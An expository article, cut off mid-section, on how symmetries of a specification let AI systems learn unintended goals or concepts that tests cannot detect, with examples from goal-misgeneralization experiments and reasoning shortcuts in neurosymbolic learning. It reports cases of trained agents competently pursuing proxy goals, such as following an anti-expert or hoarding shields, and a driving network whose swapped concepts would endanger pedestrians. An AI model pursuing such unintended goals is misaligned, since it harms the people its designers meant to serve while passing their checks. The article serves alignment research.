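# Symmetries of a specification and goal misgeneralization that cannot be detected

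## How a specification can leave a goal undecided

A designer who wants a machine to pursue a goal has to convey that goal through rules, a score for good results, examples, or judgements about which of two results is better. Whatever the designer supplies is a *specification*. A specification often fits more than one goal, so a system that learns from it may end up with a goal the designer didn't intend. Each goal that fits a specification is a *reading* of it, and the designer's own goal is the *intended reading*.

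Sometimes two readings of a specification agree on everything the designer can check. A system that has learned the wrong goal then passes the same tests as one that has learned the right goal. The mathematics of symmetry describes this agreement precisely. The relevant work has no common founding paper. It comes from neurosymbolic learning, which joins neural networks to logical rules, from mathematical logic, and from the study of how to infer rewards from behaviour.

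### Goal misgeneralization and its neighbours

A trained system shows *goal misgeneralization* when it stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations. In one, an agent learned to run to the end of a video-game level instead of to the coin, which was always at the end during training.

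*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that shows how goal misgeneralization differs from a loss of competence. An agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start, earning a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative one for each mistake. During training, an expert bot visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. The experimenters then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always takes a wrong order. The agent followed it just as skilfully past every obstacle, even though it could observe the negative reward it was accumulating. It had kept its competence and used it to pursue the goal "follow your partner". When the experimenters instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. It had lost its competence, and no goal makes sense of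 its behaviour. Following the anti-expert also does more damage than incompetence, since the follower ends well below zero, while an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this game.

This definition uses "goal" in a weak sense that does not require a desire or an inner representation of a goal. Shah and colleagues require only that the behaviour can be seen as performing some task well, and that the system could quickly learn to perform the intended task in the new setting. They also note that several goals may fit the same behaviour in a given setting.

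Goal misgeneralization also differs from failures caused by a wrong specification. In the sphere game the reward was correct for every move, so a wrong reward can't explain the failure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, attributes *specification gaming* to an incorrect specification, while goal misgeneralization can come from an underspecified one, where several goals fit the training data but differ on new data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) classifies the cases slightly differently. It lists underspecification as a frequent cause of misspecification, and stresses that goal misgeneralization can occur even when the goal is perfectly specified. The two usages can be reconciled, because a reward function may be correct in every conceivable situation while the situations that occur in training leave the goal open. The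 reward and those situations together determine the goal, if anything does. Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization can also occur in the same system.

### Exchanges that leave an instruction true

Suppose someone tells a robot to sort cups and plates into a left box and a right box, putting each kind in its own box. Of the four ways to assign each kind to a box, two follow the instruction: cups left and plates right, or the reverse. Swapping the boxes turns each of these arrangements into the other, so the instruction is still followed.

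Such an exchange is a *permutation*, a rearrangement of a set of items that a further rearrangement can undo. A permutation that leaves the specification unchanged is a *symmetry* of it. The symmetries of a specification form a *group*, which means that carrying out one after another gives a symmetry, doing nothing is a symmetry, and each symmetry can be undone by a symmetry. The robot's instruction has two symmetries, the exchange and doing nothing. The *orbit* of a reading is the set of all readings that the symmetries can turn it into, which here contains both permitted arrangements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* (2003) explains that a symmetry group divides things into equivalence classes. These classes are the orbits, so each reading belongs to exactly one orbit.

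With a third box, the kinds can go into separate boxes in six ways, and the six permutations of the boxes can turn any of these arrangements into any other. The owner then adds that cups go in box 1. Two permutations leave box 1 where it is: doing nothing, and exchanging boxes 2 and 3. They make up the *stabilizer* of box 1 and correspond to the freedom that remains, since the plates may still go in either of the other two boxes. The size of an orbit always equals the size of the group divided by the size of the stabilizer, so box 1 can move to 6 ÷ 2 = 3 places.

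*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf, 2026) uses this theorem to count the wrong readings open to a neural network that has to satisfy logical rules. The group may include only symmetries that the rules share with the network's beliefs about its input. A network that already rates two items differently has broken the symmetry between them, but its ratings may not match what the designer intended.

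### The argument from invariance

Write *g* for a goal, σ for an exchange, and σ*g* for the goal into which σ turns *g*. Let *f* stand for a kind of observation, so that *f*(*g*) is everything an observer of that kind could ever record when *g* is the true goal. The basic argument then takes two lines:

If *f*(*g*) = *f*(σ*g*), both goals produce the same data.

Therefore no amount of data from *f* separates *g* from σ*g*.

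Even infinitely many observations cannot settle a goal that an exact invariance leaves undecided. The more familiar worry about testing is that observations are finite. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a result by Agarwal that finite observations cannot in general certify how a system behaves over an unbounded range of inputs. In that case, more observations at least shrink the untested part of the range.

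The argument does not need a group either. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, state it for any two reward functions *R*₁ and *R*₂ with *f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂). Their *invariance partition* puts reward functions in the same class when a given source of data cannot distinguish them. A sensible learning algorithm with unlimited data will find the right class, but something other than the data determines which member of the class it selects.

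Whether a difference can be detected depends on the choice of *f*. In the two-box case, a test that checks only whether cups and plates are apart gives the same result for both of the robot's arrangements, but a look into the left box shows which one the robot chose. "Undetectable" therefore means undetectable by a stated kind of observation, and two readings are *observationally equivalent* only with respect to that kind. Galileo's ship is the classic case. A view of the coast would show whether the ship is moving, but Galileo argued in his dialogue of 1632 that no experiment inside the cabin can show whether it is at rest or moving smoothly if the experimenter refers to nothing outside, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts.

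Philosophers of physics disagree about how much follows from a symmetry alone. On the orthodox view, surveyed in *Symmetries and Measurements* (Murgueitio Ramírez, 2024), a theory's symmetries show that nobody can measure a quantity they change, such as absolute velocity in Newtonian mechanics. A recent dissenting view is that absolute motion is measurable there after all. The two-line argument does not depend on which view is right, because it takes the invariance of the observations as a premise, whereas defenders of the orthodox view try to derive it from the invariance of the laws. Somebody still has to establish that premise, because proving that exchanging the boxes leaves an instruction unchanged does not prove that it leaves the robot's tests unchanged.

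An undecided goal is not always a problem. Skalse and colleagues compare the ambiguity of the data with the *ambiguity tolerance* of its intended use. If *h* is the result somebody wants from the learned reward, the ambiguity is harmless when any two rewards that produce the same data, *f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂), also produce the same result, *h*(*R*₁) = *h*(*R*₂). An owner who only wants cups and plates kept apart can accept either arrangement, but not if a second machine takes its cups from the left box.

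### States, rewards and policies

Much of the literature describes goals within a *Markov decision process*, a simple model of acting over time. At each moment the world is in some *state*, and the agent chooses an *action*. A *transition* to a next state follows, often partly by chance. A *reward* function gives each transition a number. The *discount* rate γ, which lies between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the *return* is the discounted total:

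return = *R*₀ + γ*R*₁ + γ²*R*₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third transition adds 8.1 to the return. A *policy* is a rule for how the agent acts in each state, and an *optimal policy* is one with the highest average return over the agent's possible starting states and random outcomes. In this setting, a goal is a reward function.

Reinforcement learning searches for a good policy given a reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations. *Reward learning* is the wider term for inferring a reward function from any kind of data, such as demonstrations or people's choices between two courses of action.

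### Three sources of equivalence

A set of constraints can have equivalent readings when some labels can be swapped without changing the constraints. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives the example of a network that learns to recognise digits from the rule that the labels of two images must add up to 3. A network that labels every 1 as 2 and every 2 as 1 obeys the rule perfectly. More pairs of images under the same rule cannot reveal the swap, because the swap leaves the rule unchanged.

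A goal can also be left undecided because some changes to a reward do not affect behaviour. Doubling every reward, for example, doubles every return, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Demonstrations by an expert who always acts optimally therefore cannot be used to distinguish the original reward from the doubled one, and the difference does not matter to someone who only wants an optimal policy. Other, less obvious changes also preserve behaviour, though some do so only while the environment's transitions stay the same.

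The remaining source is features that merely coincide in the training data, and it is the one closest to the experiments on goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. "Go to the corner" is then a *proxy goal*, one that mostly calls for the same behaviour as "go to the cheese". The paper calls a maze *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Training in such a maze never discourages pursuing the proxy.

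One can read this as a symmetry that exchanges "cheese" and "corner" in the statement of the goal. When the cheese is in the corner, the exchange changes no rewards, so it is a symmetry of the training data. When the cheese is elsewhere, the exchange changes which behaviour earns the reward, so it is not a symmetry of the task. This reading is an inference from the definition, which involves no group and runs in only one direction, because a policy may be optimal for the true goal in a non-distinguishing maze without being optimal for the proxy. The word "symmetry" is exact only if the two goals assign the same rewards throughout training. More data of the same kind can break a symmetry that belongs only to the data, provided the new mazes put the cheese in other places. Correcting the network with the swapped digits requires a different kind of evidence, such as another rule or a correct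 label.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when that goal only nearly coincides with the intended one in training. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world to collect apples and avoid monsters, and it could pick up shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and the agent concentrated on shields. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. The training data could have separated the two goals, because the agent had earned reward for apples and never for shields. Goal misgeneralization therefore includes detectable errors as well as undetectable ones. The argument from invariance covers goals that coincide exactly in training, but when they nearly coincide, as here, the outcome depends on how strongly training punishes the rare differences.

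### From mistaken concepts to mistaken goals

Research on constraint sets is mostly about concepts, such as which images count as a 2, but it applies to goals because people state goals in concepts. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) give the example of a driving system that must stop exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights and red lights for pedestrians still stops at the right times. They call such a wrong but successful assignment of meanings a *reasoning shortcut*, and point out that it cannot be detected from the accuracy of the driving decisions, even if the training set contains every combination of pedestrians and lights. The mistake is harmless if the network is used only for those decisions, but it becomes dangerous if engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that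 may cross red lights in an emergency. When there is a pedestrian on the road and the light is not red, the network reports a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on.

In symbols, let α be the exchange of the two concepts and *G* the goal as a function of concepts. A system that applies *G* to its own swapped concepts pursues *G* ∘ α. Under the first rule, *G* ∘ α equals *G*, because "pedestrian or red light" means the same in either order. Under the ambulance rule, *G* ∘ α differs from *G*, because that rule treats pedestrians and red lights differently. The step from concepts to goals is again an inference, since the systems that Marconato and colleagues discuss predict labels and do not plan. The inference holds for any system that evaluates its goal using concepts it has learned. A system without such concepts, like the mouse in the maze, can still acquire a wrong goal,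 but through its rewards and training situations.

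## Constraint sets that stay true when labels are exchanged

The driving system that confuses pedestrians with red lights is a *neurosymbolic predictor*. In such a system, a neural network turns raw input, such as a camera image, into concepts, and a reasoning component then applies rules to those concepts. The designer writes the rules in advance, but the training data normally contain only inputs and correct answers, not labels for the concepts. The network therefore has to learn the concepts from whether the final answers are right.

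### Learning concepts from answers

In a standard test task, MNIST-Addition, the network sees two images of handwritten digits, and training supplies only their sum. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, describe how DeepProbLog, a well-known neurosymbolic system, learns from such data. The network gives each image a probability for every digit, and the system adds up the probabilities of all digit pairs that have the right sum. For a sum of 3, the total is

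P(3) = p₁(0)p₂(3) + p₁(1)p₂(2) + p₁(2)p₂(1) + p₁(3)p₂(0),

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first image shows a 0, and so on. Training pushes this total up. Swapping 1 and 2 throughout makes the two middle terms trade places and leaves the total unchanged, so training on sums of 3 does nothing to discourage the swap.

Errors of this kind appeared in early neurosymbolic systems, according to a later overview by Marconato and colleagues, but they were formalized only recently. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), which trained systems on a sequence of tasks, reported reasoning shortcuts even where the rules were detailed and the reasoning was exact. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, from the same year, gave a formal definition, which requires a shortcut to fit the training data as well as any assignment of concepts can. Such errors are easy to overlook because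 a programmer who writes a rule about red lights expects the symbol "red light" to refer to red lights, as it would in an ordinary program, but training only ensures that the symbols produce the right answers.

Marconato and colleagues also showed in 2023 how to count the shortcuts. Let β be the rule that leads from concepts to the answer, and let α describe how the network reads the concepts, so that it reports α(*g*) when the true combination is *g*. A reading α fits the data perfectly if

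β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every combination *g* that occurs in training.

The number of shortcuts is the number of such readings, excluding the intended one. This count assumes that an image determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the answer.

The rule "stop exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light" covers four combinations of pedestrian and light. The network has to classify an empty road with no red light correctly, or the car would stop unnecessarily. It can classify each of the other three combinations as any of those three, since all of them mean "stop". This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings that fit the data perfectly, of which 26 are shortcuts, if the network is flexible enough to learn them all. Only one of the 26 simply exchanges pedestrians and red lights. Another outputs a red light and no pedestrian whenever the car has to stop. Blends of these mappings, in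 any proportions, fit the data equally well, although not every system can represent them.

The formula also indicates that shortcuts depend on the rules, the combinations that occur in training, the training objective and the kinds of reading the network's architecture permits. Marconato and colleagues consider the rules the main factor, and in their experiments shortcuts appeared even with large and unbiased data sets.

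### Outputs, labels and valid mappings

Takemura and colleagues concentrate on the rules and ask when they leave only the intended reading. They treat this as a *constraint satisfaction problem*, in which one looks for values of some variables that satisfy a list of constraints. Their version has three ingredients:

- *N* is a set of neural outputs. Each output stands for the network's response to one true concept, so *n*₁ is its response to images of a 1.
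- *S* is a set of labels, such as the digits 0 to 3.
- *C* is a set of constraints on how the outputs may receive labels.

A concept mapping φ gives each output a label. For example, if φ(*n*₁) = 2, the network labels every 1 as 2. The set Φ contains the *valid mappings*, which satisfy all the constraints. The paper assumes that the intended mapping φ* is valid, and every other valid mapping is a reasoning shortcut. Most of the theory covers only one-to-one mappings, which use each label exactly once. This is a narrower class than the readings α above, because φ renames each concept the same way wherever it occurs.

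A permutation σ of the labels acts on a mapping by renaming its results: the network first assigns a label, and σ then replaces that label with another. If σ turns every valid mapping into a valid mapping, it is a symmetry of the problem, and these symmetries form the *automorphism group*. In symbols,

Aut = {σ : σ ∘ φ ∈ Φ for every φ ∈ Φ}.

A one-to-one mapping uses every label, so any σ that moves at least one label changes it. If the constraints have even one symmetry that moves a label, then some reading other than the intended one also satisfies them.

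### Four digits and eight readings

The simplest example in the paper has four outputs, the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3, and two constraints:

φ(*n*₀) + φ(*n*₃) = 3 and φ(*n*₁) + φ(*n*₂) = 3.

The designer intends each digit to receive its own name. Of the 24 one-to-one mappings, eight satisfy the constraints. Only two pairs of different labels add up to 3, namely 0 with 3 and 1 with 2. The output *n*₀ can take any of the four labels, and *n*₃ must then take its partner. The remaining pair can go to *n*₁ and *n*₂ in either order, which gives 4 × 2 = 8 mappings. Each arises from the intended one by a permutation of the labels:

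| φ(*n*₀) | φ(*n*₁) | φ(*n*₂) | φ(*n*₃) | Permutation of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | none (the intended mapping) |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 ↔ 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 ↔ 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 ↔ 3 and 1 ↔ 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 ↔ 1 and 2 ↔ 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 ↔ 2 and 1 ↔ 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 → 1 → 3 → 2 → 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 → 2 → 3 → 1 → 0 |

All eight permutations send labels that add up to 3 to labels that also add up to 3, so each one preserves both constraints for every valid mapping. No other permutation does this. For example, swapping only 0 and 1 turns the intended mapping into (1, 0, 2, 3), where φ(*n*₀) + φ(*n*₃) is 4. The automorphism group therefore has exactly eight members, and the eight valid mappings form a single orbit.

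The group is the symmetry group of a square whose corners are labeled so that 0 is diagonally opposite 3 and 1 is opposite 2. It consists of the eight permutations that keep opposite corners opposite, which are the square's rotations and reflections. *Symmetry in Constraint Programming* (Gent, Petrie and Puget, 2006) lists the same eight symmetries for a chessboard.

Takemura and colleagues explain this example differently. No constraint links the outputs *n*₀ and *n*₃ to the outputs *n*₁ and *n*₂, and they attribute the shortcuts to independent rearrangements within each of these two parts. But swaps within the parts explain only the first four rows of the table. In the last four, the pairs of labels change places, which alters both parts at once, so connecting all eight rows requires the label symmetries.

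How much harm a shortcut does depends on what the labels are used for. A later program that only distinguishes the pair 0 and 3 from the pair 1 and 2 works correctly under the first four mappings and gets every digit wrong under the last four. A program that has to recognise a 1 requires φ(*n*₁) = 1, which is true of only two of the eight mappings. A goal that depends only on which digits add up to 3 has the same result under all eight.

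### Rotations that survive when every swap fails

An obvious way to look for shortcuts is to swap two labels in a valid mapping and check whether the constraints still hold. Takemura and colleagues call a set of constraints *discriminative* if swapping two labels in a valid mapping never produces another valid mapping. The four-digit example fails this condition because its constraints still hold after swapping 1 and 2.

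The condition is necessary for uniqueness. Swapping two labels in the intended mapping always produces a different one-to-one mapping, so if the intended mapping is the only valid one, every swap must give an invalid one.

It would be convenient if the converse held too. Ten digits have only 45 possible swaps, but more than 3.6 million permutations. A small example shows that the converse is false. There are three outputs and the labels 0, 1 and 2, with arithmetic that wraps around, so that 2 + 1 = 0 (this is arithmetic *modulo 3*). The constraints are:

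φ(*n*₁) = φ(*n*₀) + 1 and φ(*n*₂) = φ(*n*₁) + 1.

The value of φ(*n*₀) determines the rest of the mapping, so the three valid mappings are (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). The rotation 0 → 1 → 2 → 0 turns each into the next, and the last into the first. The automorphism group consists of this rotation, the rotation by two steps and the identity.

Yet no swap of two labels turns one valid mapping into another. In all three valid mappings, the labels count upwards around the circle, as the constraints require. Swapping any two of the three labels reverses the direction, so every swap violates the constraints. For example, swapping 0 and 1 turns (0, 1, 2) into (1, 0, 2), which counts downwards. The constraints don't fix where the counting starts, so they allow all three rotations, one for each starting point. The same kind of rule for the twelve hours of a clock face would leave twelve readings,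 and a test of swaps would again find none of the wrong ones.

The modulo-3 example also shows that shortcuts can arise even when the constraints are all connected. We can represent the connections as a graph with a point for each output and a line between any two outputs that occur in the same constraint. This graph has two separate pieces in the four-digit example but forms a connected chain in the modulo-3 example.

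Nor does uniqueness require a connected drawing. The benchmark task MNIST-Half has five outputs, the labels 0 to 4 and four constraints:

φ(*n*₀) + φ(*n*₀) = 0, φ(*n*₀) + φ(*n*₁) = 1, φ(*n*₂) + φ(*n*₃) = 5 and φ(*n*₂) + φ(*n*₄) = 6.

The first constraint forces *n*₀ to be 0, and the second then forces *n*₁ to be 1. Of the remaining labels 2, 3 and 4, only 2 and 3 add up to 5, so *n*₂ is either 2 or 3. If it were 3, *n*₄ would also have to be 3, but a one-to-one mapping cannot use a label twice. Hence *n*₂ is 2, *n*₃ is 3 and *n*₄ is 4, as intended. The drawing has two pieces, but the sums within each piece overlap enough to determine every label. Takemura and colleagues leave open whether some combination of connected and sufficiently strong constraints guarantees a unique reading.

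### Symmetries of the constraints and of the solutions

In these examples, the symmetry is visible in the constraints. This is not always so, which is why research on constraint satisfaction has two definitions of symmetry. *Symmetry definitions for constraint satisfaction problems* (Cohen et al., 2006) distinguishes *solution symmetries*, which preserve the set of solutions, from *constraint symmetries*, which preserve the constraints themselves. Both definitions cover any exchange of variable–value pairs, where a pair is an assignment such as "*n*₁ has label 2". A permutation of the labels is the special case that treats all variables alike.

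Cohen and colleagues define constraint symmetries using the *microstructure complement*. Its points are the variable–value pairs, and its edges join pairs that cannot occur together, either because a constraint forbids the combination or because one variable would receive two values. A constraint symmetry is a permutation of the points that preserves the edges. Poremba (2020) explains in *Static Symmetry Breaking in Many-Sorted Finite Model Finding* that a solution is a selection of points, one for each variable, that contains no complete edge. A constraint symmetry turns any such selection into another one, so it is also a solution symmetry.

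The reverse fails, as a small change to the four-digit example shows. The four labels add up to 6, so once the labels of *n*₀ and *n*₃ sum to 3, the other two must as well, and the second constraint is redundant. If we replace it with the condition that φ(*n*₁) × φ(*n*₂) is at most 2, the eight solutions stay the same, since the remaining pair has a product of either 0 or 2. But swapping 0 and 3 no longer preserves the constraints. The new condition permits *n*₁ and *n*₂ to have the labels 0 and 1, whose product is 0, while the swap turns these into 3 and 1, whose product is 3. The labels 0 and 1 never occur together on these outputs in an actual solution, so the swap is still a solution symmetry, but someone who inspected the rewritten constraints would miss it.

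Gent and colleagues point out that two descriptions of the same problem can have different constraint symmetries, and that a modeller may hide a symmetry by accident. They add that solution symmetries do not depend on how the problem is described, but finding all of them may require finding all the solutions first. Cohen and colleagues note that some problems have many more solution symmetries than constraint symmetries.

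Mestres and Ruiz de Angulo (2017) argue in *Constraint Symmetries* that constraint symmetry is harder to define than it appears. Take two variables *x* and *y* with values 0 or 1 and the constraint *x* + *y* = 1. Exchanging "*x* = 0" with "*y* = 0" preserves the list of forbidden combinations, but it turns the solution *x* = 0, *y* = 1 into "*y* = 0 and *y* = 1", which gives *y* two values at once. Preserving what the constraints forbid is therefore not sufficient for a symmetry. They also find that the microstructure complement misses many exchanges that preserve the constraints and the solutions. Their objections concern exchanges between different variables. For permutations of labels, which leave each variable in its place, their results imply that the competing definitions agree.

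Takemura and colleagues define their automorphism group on the set of valid mappings, so it consists of solution symmetries. A designer who sees a label symmetry in the constraints therefore knows, without any search, that there are shortcuts. If no symmetry is visible, the designer has learned little, because an equivalent set of constraints might reveal one, and because constraints can also allow several readings that no label symmetry connects.

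### Why classical symmetry breaking does not help

Constraint programmers have studied symmetries for decades and have effective ways to remove them, which they use to make solvers faster. A solver that has ruled out one arrangement wastes time if it then tries all the symmetric versions. Gent and colleagues give the example of 32 golfers who play in eight groups of four each week for ten weeks, with no two golfers in the same group more than once. One otherwise sensible formulation of this problem gives each solution more than 10¹⁹⁸ symmetric versions.

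*Symmetry breaking* avoids the repetition, often by adding constraints that exclude some of the symmetric versions. Akgün, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster Symmetry Breaking Constraints for Abstract Structures*, call such a constraint *sound* if it never excludes all members of a class of equivalent assignments, and *complete* if it keeps exactly one member of each class. The most widely used method puts the variables in a fixed order and keeps whichever equivalent assignment comes first in dictionary order. The order of the variables is arbitrary, but this does not matter for the golfers, because any version of the timetable is as good as any other.

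The choice of which version to keep matters when only one is intended. In the four-digit example, a solver that processes the outputs in the order *n*₀, *n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃ keeps (0, 1, 2, 3), which happens to be correct. If it processes *n*₁ first and then *n*₀, *n*₂ and *n*₃, it gives *n*₁ the smallest possible label and keeps the mapping φ(*n*₁) = 0, φ(*n*₀) = 1, φ(*n*₂) = 3 and φ(*n*₃) = 2, in which every digit has the wrong name. Both runs use a sound and complete method and end with a single valid mapping and no remaining symmetry.

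A designer who wants the intended reading therefore needs information about which member of the orbit it is. A pin such as φ(*n*₁) = 1 provides some of that information, but a dictionary order only selects a member by convention. Takemura and colleagues draw the same distinction between classical symmetry breaking, which is used to find any solution efficiently, and their own task of showing that a particular mapping is the only one.

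### Checking whether the intended reading is unique

Their verification algorithm takes the outputs, the labels, the constraints and the intended mapping as its input, and it proceeds as follows:

1. It sets up the space of all one-to-one mappings from outputs to labels and adds the constraints.
2. It tests the intended mapping against each constraint. If the mapping violates one, the algorithm stops and reports that the intended mapping is invalid.
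3. It removes the intended mapping from the search space.
4. It searches for all other mappings that satisfy the constraints.
5. If it finds none, it reports that the problem is free of shortcuts. Otherwise it returns the mappings it found, each of which is a shortcut.

The search uses *answer set programming*, a form of logic programming in which a solver can list every solution of a set of rules. Each constraint rules out a situation, such as the labels of *n*₀ and *n*₃ having a sum other than 3. The algorithm returns seven shortcuts in the four-digit example, two in the modulo-3 example and none for MNIST-Half. Because the search covers all valid mappings, it finds shortcuts whether they come from swaps, rotations or no symmetry at all.

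The input must include the intended mapping. A solver could count the valid mappings without it, but a count of one would not show that the remaining mapping is correct. The badly chosen dictionary order above leaves exactly one mapping, and only the test in step 2 detects the mistake. The designer must therefore already be able to write down what each output should mean. The algorithm examines only the constraints, not a trained network, so its list of shortcuts shows which errors the specification permits. A particular network may have learned any of them or none.

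Takemura and colleagues proved that deciding whether only one mapping satisfies the constraints is *coNP-complete*, even when the intended mapping is known. For problems in the class coNP, every "no" answer has short evidence that can be checked quickly. Here the evidence is one alternative mapping that satisfies the constraints. A "yes" answer means that no alternative exists, and there is no known way to give similarly short evidence for that in every case. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in coNP.

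The proof translates logical formulas into labelling problems. Each variable of a formula gets two outputs and two labels, "true" and "false", and the outputs can take the labels in either order, so every permitted mapping makes each variable either true or false. The intended mapping makes all of them true and is valid by construction. A further constraint requires any other mapping to satisfy the formula. The intended mapping would distort the count if it also satisfied the formula, so the proof adds a variable that the formula requires to be false. Shortcuts then exist exactly when the formula has a solution. A method that could quickly decide whether any constraint set permits only one mapping could therefore also quickly decide whether any such formula can be satisfied, which is the standard example of a hard problem.

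The translation pairs each shortcut with exactly one solution of the formula, so counting the shortcuts is as hard as counting the solutions. This makes the counting problem *#P-complete*, meaning that it is as hard as any problem of counting solutions that are each easy to check. These results concern the worst case, and a particular set of constraints may be much easier.

The authors tried the algorithm on eight tasks from RSBench, a suite of benchmarks for reasoning shortcuts. They ran it once with arbitrary mappings, which may give several outputs the same label, and once with one-to-one mappings, and stopped the search after 10,000 solutions:

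| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts, any mapping | Shortcuts, one-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| CLE4EVR (visual logic) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| Kandinsky (visual logic) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |

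Each run took about half a second or less. Requiring one-to-one mappings removed all shortcuts in two of the eight tasks and left one shortcut in each of two others. In MNIST-XOR, the remaining shortcut swaps 0 and 1. XOR depends only on whether two binary digits differ, and swapping 0 and 1 does not change that.

The four arithmetic tasks give the clearest evidence, because their rules contain everything needed to count the valid mappings. For the driving and visual logic tasks, the paper derives its constraints from two to eight artificial examples written by hand, and it reduces the Kandinsky task from 18 concepts to 8. A full training set would add constraints, and each one can only remove valid mappings. The large counts for driving therefore show how many shortcuts remain when eight examples constrain 21 concepts, and the complete driving data could leave fewer. The paper warns that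 its counts may be too high for this reason.

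## Alternative readings that no symmetry explains

A symmetry that moves a label proves that a specification has more than one reading. But a specification with no symmetry can still leave its terms undecided. The rule for stopping the car is an example with only two concepts.

### A stop rule without symmetries

Write the reports of the two detectors as two digits, with the pedestrian first, the red light second and 1 for "yes". The car must stop when the reports are 01, 10 or 11. If training supplies only the answer "stop" for a scene, all three reports fit it, although only one describes the scene correctly. The only way to relabel a yes-or-no detector is to flip its reports, so there are four ways to treat the pair:

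| Detectors flipped | 01 becomes | 10 becomes | 11 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 01 | 10 | 11 |
| pedestrian | 11 | 00 | 01 |
| red light | 00 | 11 | 10 |
| both | 10 | 01 | 00 |

Every flip turns one of the three reports into 00, and the car drives on when the report is 00. The only symmetry is therefore the one that changes nothing, but each scene still has two wrong readings.

Suppose the rule is instead "stop when exactly one of the two is present". Only 01 and 10 lead to a stop, and flipping both detectors swaps them. This rule has fewer solutions than the original but more symmetries, so counting symmetries is a poor way to estimate the number of readings.

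Exchanging pedestrians with red lights, as in the earlier discussion of this car, is a different operation, which swaps the two detectors but leaves "yes" and "no" alone. It preserves the original rule and turns 10 into 01, but it leaves 11 unchanged, so it does not connect 11 with the other two solutions. An auditor who knew only about this exchange would expect a confused network to report 11 correctly whenever a pedestrian and a red light appear together. But another of the 26 shortcuts reports only a red light whenever the car has to stop, so a network with that shortcut reports 01 even when both are present. The ambulance would then drive on in a scene that the auditor had no reason to worry about.

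Takemura and colleagues acknowledge this gap, noting that an automorphism group that contains only the identity does not imply a unique valid mapping.

### Which relabellings count as symmetries

Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, takes up a related question: how many of the alternative readings do symmetries account for? The answer depends on which relabellings are allowed. Call each slot that receives a value a *position*, such as the colour of the first object in a picture. Xu distinguishes three definitions:

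- *Global* symmetry applies one permutation of the labels at every position. This is the definition that Takemura and colleagues use.
- *Typed* symmetry allows one permutation for each type of attribute, so colours and shapes have separate permutations, but all objects share them.
- *Componentwise* symmetry allows a separate permutation at each position, so the colour names of the first object can change independently of those of the second.

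The choice between typed and componentwise symmetry depends on how the system is built. If one network recognises the colours of all objects, a systematic renaming affects every object in the same way, as in the typed definition. If each position has its own network, the networks can come to rename colours differently, as in the componentwise definition.

Global symmetry requires all positions to share a single set of labels. In its original form, it also requires as many labels as positions, because each mapping must use every label exactly once. The benchmarks for driving and visual logic do not meet these conditions. In CLE4EVR, objects differ in colour, shape, material and size. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with ten colours and ten shapes, while Xu uses the published code's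 default settings, which have two colours, three shapes, two materials and three sizes. In both versions the attributes have different numbers of values, and no permutation of colours is also a permutation of sizes. The driving benchmarks have twenty independent yes-or-no concepts but only two labels, so a one-to-one mapping is impossible.

This affects how to read the count of 5,759 one-to-one shortcuts that Takemura and colleagues report for CLE4EVR. A one-to-one mapping of eight outputs needs eight shared labels, but the default version has ten values of four different types. Takemura and colleagues must have translated the attributes into a common set of labels, though their paper does not say how. Xu does not dispute the count under that translation, but objects that the definition leaves the translation open and that different translations can lead to different conclusions.

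### A false alarm from padding

Xu demonstrates the problem on CLE4EVR's default rule, which requires two objects to match in colour, shape and material. Two objects can satisfy it in 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 ways, one for each combination they can share. To measure how much the symmetries explain, Xu calculates what share of the 66 pairs of solutions are *unexplained*, meaning that no symmetry turns one solution into the other.

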